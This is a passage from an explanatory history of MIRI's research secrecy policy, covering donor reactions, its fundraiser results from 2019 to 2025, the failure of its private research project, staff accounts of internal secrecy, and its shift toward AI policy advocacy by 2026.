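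The public work was also not a reliable sample of the private work. Kosoy, whose learning algorithm was among the research MIRI described to donors, has said that MIRI funds her but does not employ her, and that she does not know its secrets. The quality of her mathematics is therefore little evidence of what the engineers were building.

Another defender interpreted the policy as milder than its wording suggests. In this interpretation, a project should be published without any bureaucracy if everyone working on it thought it should obviously be public. MIRI only wanted to spare researchers from having to decide too early, and to make it socially comfortable for them to decide against publishing. That would have been a better policy than the one MIRI announced, which kept even harmless results private by default, but donors could not tell which version the staff followed.

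### Where the money went

The reviewer wrote his donation decisions in rot13, a simple letter-substitution cipher, so that readers could reach their own conclusions first. In the 2019 entry on MIRI, he praised its "highly non-replaceable and groundbreaking work" but said he could not donate "in good faith" given the lack of disclosure. He added that MIRI already had quite a large budget. His 2018 entry is almost identical but also mentions MIRI's large reserves.

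His other choices suggest that disclosure mattered more to him than MIRI's finances. He planned to give again to the Center for Human-Compatible AI, although he estimated that it had enough money for 2.2 years and MIRI had enough for 1.4. He thought the Center's reserves made its need less urgent, but he could read its research and was impressed by it.

He also planned to give to the Long-Term Future Fund, which pools donations and grants them to projects meant to improve humanity's long-run prospects. The fund had granted MIRI $50,000 in April 2019 and supported it again in April 2020, so a little of his money may still have reached MIRI. Giving to the fund loosely followed his own proposed remedy, that small donors leave the decision to people who may know more.

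Open Philanthropy mattered far more. When it made its 2019 grant, it said its view of the case for and against supporting MIRI had changed little, and it left the amount to the combined judgement of a committee that advised it on such organisations. This fell short of the vouching the reviewer had proposed, because the foundation did not tell other donors that an expert had read the private research and found it good. Because the foundation's view had changed little, MIRI was still benefiting from its work on logical induction, which it had published before the policy began.

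### The fundraiser's result

MIRI raised $601,120 from more than 259 donors in December 2019, compared with $947,000 in its 2018 fundraiser and $2.5 million in 2017. Donors gave a fifth of the 2019 total in a single minute on December 3, when Facebook was matching donations to charities. Facebook's $7 million matching pool ran out within 14 seconds.

MIRI had predicted in 2018 that nondisclosure would make fundraising harder, and its review of the fundraiser lists the policy among eight possible causes of the shortfall. Several donors had said that they disagreed with the policy or that they lacked the evidence to compare MIRI with other charities. MIRI noted that the 2019 review had prominently made the same complaints. The other possible causes were:

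- Cryptocurrency, especially Ether, was worth much less than in 2017, and some donors were waiting for a better price.
- Changes to US tax deductions in 2018 had altered how much some people gave, and when.
- MIRI took part in only one scheme that matched donations, down from three in 2018.
- Its budget had grown so much that donors may have expected an extra dollar to achieve less.
- A handful of large donors, many of them irregular, usually decided the total, and this time nobody gave more than $100,000.
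- Some supporters who had taken well-paid jobs in order to donate had since moved into direct work on the problems they cared about.
- MIRI had encouraged people to give sooner rather than later, which may have drawn donations forward into 2017 and 2018.

MIRI said it did not know how much each of these mattered, and the fundraising totals don't show it either. Between the 2017 and 2018 fundraisers, cryptocurrency crashed, the tax rules changed, and MIRI announced its nondisclosure policy. All three applied in both 2018 and 2019, so none easily explains why donations fell by a further $346,000 in 2019. Nondisclosure may still have contributed if donors were willing to wait one year for results but not two. The loss of two matching schemes and the absence of one or two rich donors could also each account for part of the fall. Vitalik Buterin's 2017 gift alone was larger than the total MIRI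 raised in the 2019 fundraiser.

Some donors also had more than one reason for giving less. The reviewer cited both secrecy and the size of MIRI's budget, and someone else might have disliked the policy while also waiting for the price of Ether to recover. To separate the causes, MIRI would have needed to ask former donors, including those who had stopped giving without explaining why, how much they would have given had it published more. It had only the comments of people who chose to write. Those comments show that nondisclosure lost MIRI some donations, but MIRI could not show the same for most of the other causes it listed.

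The financial damage was small. The shortfall equaled about three weeks of spending, and Open Philanthropy's next grant was about nineteen times that amount. The reviewer had suggested that an institute with well-informed major donors could decide it no longer needed small ones. By the spring of 2020, MIRI could nearly have afforded to do without small donors, who still had no public assurance that anyone outside MIRI had examined its research.

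## What became of the research and the funding, 2020–2026

A year after asking donors for $1 million, MIRI gave up on most of the research it had wanted the money for. In its December update, MIRI (2020) reported limited progress on the new research directions and quoted Soares as saying that the private project he had been most excited about had "largely failed". He meant that neither he nor Yudkowsky had enough hope in it to keep it as their main work.

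### The December 2020 verdict

Soares described the project as an attempt to find practical foundations for alignable AI that did not rely on gradient descent, which his 2018 post had already disclosed. He did not say what the researchers had built or where they had got stuck. He was also unsure whether to blame MIRI's execution, the difficulty of the subject or the underlying theory. The cause matters to anyone considering similar work, because the approach deserves another attempt if MIRI carried out a sound theory badly, but not if the theory was flawed. Soares did not list secrecy as a possible cause, but MIRI had chosen to work largely without outside critics, who are good at catching both poor execution and flawed theory.

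A year earlier, Soares had expected exciting results "before too long". By the end of 2020, he thought the work was going too slowly for the time left before AGI, and that a project that slow should be replaced by one with a real chance of succeeding.

MIRI partly credited the pandemic for the decision. Many of its researchers had spent the year living and working together in the countryside, where they found that they tested ideas and changed course faster. The biggest change was to move away from the research begun in 2017.

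The defender of MIRI had feared hearing in about five years that the approach was doomed, but the news came after one year. MIRI deserves credit for saying so plainly, since nobody outside could have discovered the failure. But donors to the 2019 fundraiser had only one warning, Soares's admission that progress was slow.

The project ended gradually. Soares and others still had some hope for the theory, and some staff stayed on to try to rescue it while others moved to different experiments. Some left MIRI because the work that suited them had been abandoned. In its newsletter, MIRI described this as "scaling back".

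The public research that MIRI found most interesting that year was mathematical. Garrabrant's "Cartesian frames" dropped the usual assumption that the boundary between an agent and its environment is fixed, and let it depend on how one divides up a physical situation. Kosoy and Alex Appel's "infra-Bayesianism" dealt with reasoners that cannot represent the true state of the world in any of their hypotheses.

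### The end of the hiring plan

Bourgon had expected to add about ten researchers by the end of 2021, but one programmer's experience suggests that the plan stalled quickly. *I applied for a MIRI job in 2020. Here's what happened next* says that the programmer applied in February 2020 and heard that MIRI was not hiring because of the pandemic. MIRI promised to get in touch when it could hire again, but never did. According to *Is MIRI actually hiring and does Buck Shlegeris still work*, the recruiter, Buck Shlegeris, left in 2020, but MIRI's website still advertised jobs and a new application brought an automatic reply in his name.

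MIRI's team was at its largest in 2020 and then shrank. An outsider who read the institute's tax filing found 11 people on the payroll at the end of 2022, and asked about it in *What is MIRI currently doing*. MIRI had 30 employees in late 2019. Payroll figures leave out outside researchers like Kosoy, so the research effort may have shrunk less than the staff did.

### What outsiders learned about the private work

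In 2018 MIRI said it would not distribute the technical details "anytime soon", and no technical account of the project appears to have followed. The project's failure weakened the case for withholding one. If the ideas did not work, they were less likely to help anyone build dangerous AI, and a description of what went wrong could have saved other researchers years of work. MIRI could answer that some staff still hoped to make the ideas work and that the dangers were still hard to foresee, but that answer could justify keeping any failed project private forever.

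MIRI did become more open about its general thinking. In 2022 it released, nearly unedited, a document that Yudkowsky had drafted in 2017. Staff had wanted to publish it for years, but they held it back because they had never managed a revision they were happy with, not because they thought it was dangerous.

A MIRI employee was blunter in the comments on *MIRI's 2025 Fundraiser*. He said the "research push of 2020/2021" was an ambitious project involving many people, and the right bet, but that it produced "(essentially) nothing". His dates do not fit a project that began in 2017 and lost its leaders' confidence in 2020, so he may have meant its last phase or an attempt to replace it. He was speaking for himself and gave no details. The research he considered a clear success was Agent Foundations, most of which MIRI had published.

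Former staff have said more about the secrecy than about the research. Kmett, who later became head of software at the chip company Groq, said his role was to clear obstacles around MIRI's work. Jessica Taylor, a researcher at MIRI from 2015 to 2017, wrote the fullest account in *My experience at and around MIRI and CFAR* (2021). She learned almost nothing about the secret projects, but she recalled that MIRI told researchers not to ask each other what they were working on, because someone with a secret project would then have to admit it existed. Instead, they were to talk to an executive, who would connect people working on similar things.

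Soares argued that privacy freed colleagues to share ideas, but Taylor described secrecy between colleagues in 2017. They could both be right, since Taylor left before the general rule of November 2018, which may have reduced secrecy inside the institute. Soares replied that he thought she was truthfully reporting what she remembered but had misunderstood some of their conversations. His example was about a plan for using advanced AI, not the rule about projects. Kosoy had not known about the internal secrecy and found it the most worrying part of Taylor's account.

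Another reader pointed out that such rules are normal for military contractors. Unlike MIRI's donors, however, the government can inspect the work it pays for.

In *Occupational Infohazards* (2021), Taylor argued that MIRI had withheld the information that staff and donors needed to evaluate its claims, and later the information they needed to judge whether the secrecy was justified. For example, she recalled Soares telling her that the pieces needed to build AGI probably already existed, but declining on safety grounds to discuss how to assemble them. Soares replied that he had not meant to say this was likely. Taylor took the December 2020 update as confirmation that he had no workable design. The update is too weak to confirm this because it concerned AI that people could align, and Taylor granted that someone might know how to build only the unsafe kind, though she had seen no sign that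 MIRI did.

She also wrote that the secrecy had contributed to her severe mental health crisis in 2017. Commenters disputed the causes, which written accounts cannot establish.

Taylor's most useful observation for donors was that secret knowledge can still be tested. Mathematicians of the fifteenth and sixteenth centuries kept their methods secret and proved they had them by winning public contests. MIRI might have done something similar by solving a problem that others had set, without explaining how. But this would have required a working method, which, by Soares's account, MIRI did not have.

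### The money that arrived anyway

MIRI ran no fundraiser in the winter of 2020. That year it had received $4.38 million from Open Philanthropy, $903,000 from the Survival and Flourishing Fund, a grantmaker concerned with humanity's long-term survival, and about $1.1 million from others. The total of $6.4 million was about $1.3 million less than MIRI spent in 2020, so it was still drawing on its reserves, though part of Open Philanthropy's latest grant was presumably still to come. MIRI had no settled plan to offer donors, and said it would make its case to them once it had one.

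Five months later, MIRI received by far the largest gift in its history, cryptocurrency from an anonymous investor that it sold for $15,592,829 (*Our all-time largest donation, and major crypto support from Vitalik Buterin*, 2021). MIRI could spend up to $2.5 million of it in each year from 2021 to 2024, and the remaining $5.6 million from 2025. The day before MIRI announced this gift, Vitalik Buterin gave it 1,050 Ether worth $4,378,159. Together the two gifts came to almost $20 million, about 33 times what the 2019 fundraiser had raised.

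Both donors gave after MIRI had announced that its main private project had largely failed, so they were evidently not paying for its results. Both had also given in 2017, before the nondisclosure policy, and their later gifts, like those made that year, came during a cryptocurrency boom. Long acquaintance with MIRI and a rise in the price of Ether seem to have mattered more to such donors than anything MIRI published or withheld.

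Even with these gifts, nobody knows whether MIRI would have raised more had it been more open. Its largest institutional supporter, Open Philanthropy, became less generous. MIRI's *Top Contributors* page lists $15.9 million in total giving from Open Philanthropy as of April 2026. The grants of 2016, 2017, 2019 and 2020 account for about $14.6 million of that, so no later grant was close to the size of the 2020 one. Secrecy may have contributed to the decline, but the foundation also had less reason to give to an institute that had dropped its main project and held about $20 million in assets at the end of 2022. The policy did not leave MIRI short of money, and MIRI did not hold another fundraiser until 2025.

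### From alignment research to policy

Bourgon became chief executive in October 2023. In a strategy update in January 2024, he wrote that alignment research was very unlikely to progress fast enough to prevent human extinction. MIRI would continue some research but would probably prioritize policy and public communication. Its main aim was now an international agreement to halt progress towards AI smarter than humans.

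The change had two causes. MIRI had lost confidence that anyone, including MIRI itself, would find a technical solution in time. A poll of most of its researchers in autumn 2023 gave a median estimate of nine years until AGI. After the release of ChatGPT, the public and politicians had also taken warnings about extinction more seriously than MIRI expected. Yudkowsky's March 2023 article in *Time*, which called for a worldwide moratorium on large AI training runs, was the magazine's most visited page for a week. Bourgon still thought policy work was very unlikely to succeed, but more likely to than any other plan he knew of.

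A dissenting note from within MIRI, included in the update, argued that research was still what MIRI did best and that MIRI should turn to technical work that could support regulation, such as safety standards. Many readers welcomed the change, but one predicted that MIRI would fail to influence politics and would only discourage people from technical research.

The new strategy made nondisclosure mostly irrelevant because it relied on public warnings. It also led MIRI to part with its Agent Foundations team, the researchers behind much of its published work. *MIRI's June 2024 Newsletter* (2024) announced the departure, and one reader asked why an institute that wanted a pause in AI development would not sponsor the research that the pause was supposed to make time for. The reply was that MIRI still sponsored some alignment research.

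MIRI remained hard to follow for a while. *MIRI's 2024 End-of-Year Update* (2024) reported enough reserves for two years. A member of its communications team agreed with a reader that the post was light on details, and explained that much of the year had gone into hiring and building new teams. The team member said donors could reasonably wait for a proper appeal in 2025.

### The 2025 fundraiser

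That appeal was much larger than the one in 2019. MIRI (2025) wanted two years of reserves, or $16 million, based on expected spending of about $8 million in 2026. It expected to end 2025 with $10 million, leaving it $6 million short. The Survival and Flourishing Fund offered to match the first $1.6 million.

| | 2019 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Target | $1 million | $6 million, including matching |
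| Raised | $601,120 | $1,802,437, plus $1.6 million in matching |
| Donors | More than 259 | About 350 |
| Best guess of next year's spending | $6.8 million | $8 million |
| Reserves sought | 1.25–1.5 years | 2 years |

By its 2025 fundraiser, MIRI was a very different organisation from the one that had appealed for money in 2019. *Announcing major new donations, and recapping the 2025 fundraiser* (2026) gives the final figures. Donors gave $582,427 on December 31 alone, nearly as much as in the whole of the 2019 fundraiser. MIRI called the 2025 fundraiser its strongest ever, but this is true only if matching money is included, because the 2017 fundraiser brought in $2.5 million. Of the roughly 350 donors, 195 were new, though the 155 returning donors gave 62% of the money.

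Donors could also see much more of MIRI's work. In September 2025 Soares and Yudkowsky had published *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a book arguing that superintelligent AI built with anything like current methods would kill everyone. It reached number seven on the *New York Times* nonfiction list. Donors could read the book and its long online supplement, watch the authors' interviews, and study the governance team's research agenda and draft international agreement to stop the race to superintelligence. MIRI still supported a little in-house alignment research, but it no longer asked donors to fund mainly undisclosed work.

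Donors could not easily judge whether the work did any good. MIRI reported that members of Congress had said the book influenced their thinking, but it did not name them, and it thought it was too early to assess the book's impact with confidence. This problem is common for groups that try to change policy, and it was milder than the one donors faced in 2019, because a donor who finds an argument in the book weak can say why.

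One reader of the appeal asked which past projects had succeeded, which failures had been reasonable bets, and what either implied about future projects. The MIRI employee who had called the research push a right bet replied that he could not offer analogies to help outsiders evaluate future projects, because MIRI intended to try things it had never tried before. He said staff seemed well calibrated when they estimated a project's chance of working out. MIRI could have supported this claim by publishing the forecasts and their outcomes, as it had once done with Garrabrant's predictions. The employee suggested that donors who wanted to buy a specific, known product should give less to MIRI.

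### MIRI's position in 2026

In January 2026 an anonymous donor offered the $2.9 million still needed to reach MIRI's $6 million goal. Shortly afterwards Dustin Moskovitz, the Facebook co-founder whose fortune pays for most of Open Philanthropy's grants, gave $10 million. MIRI said its reserves had roughly tripled. Adding the roughly $16 million in new money to the $10 million MIRI had expected to hold gives about $26 million, or a little over three years of spending at $8 million a year, before subtracting what it spent during 2026. Donors to the December fundraiser supplied about a ninth of the new money, not counting the grant that matched their gifts.

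MIRI now describes its work as research and public outreach to help prevent human extinction from superintelligent AI. It says on its website that its efforts "failed to prevent the current emergency" and that the alignment problem is not on track to be solved in time. In early November 2026, the latest posts it listed included a memo on the Chinese government's statements about AI governance and the launch of AI StopWatch, a channel for news and analysis. None announced a 2026 fundraiser, but MIRI had held its 2019 and 2025 fundraisers in December.
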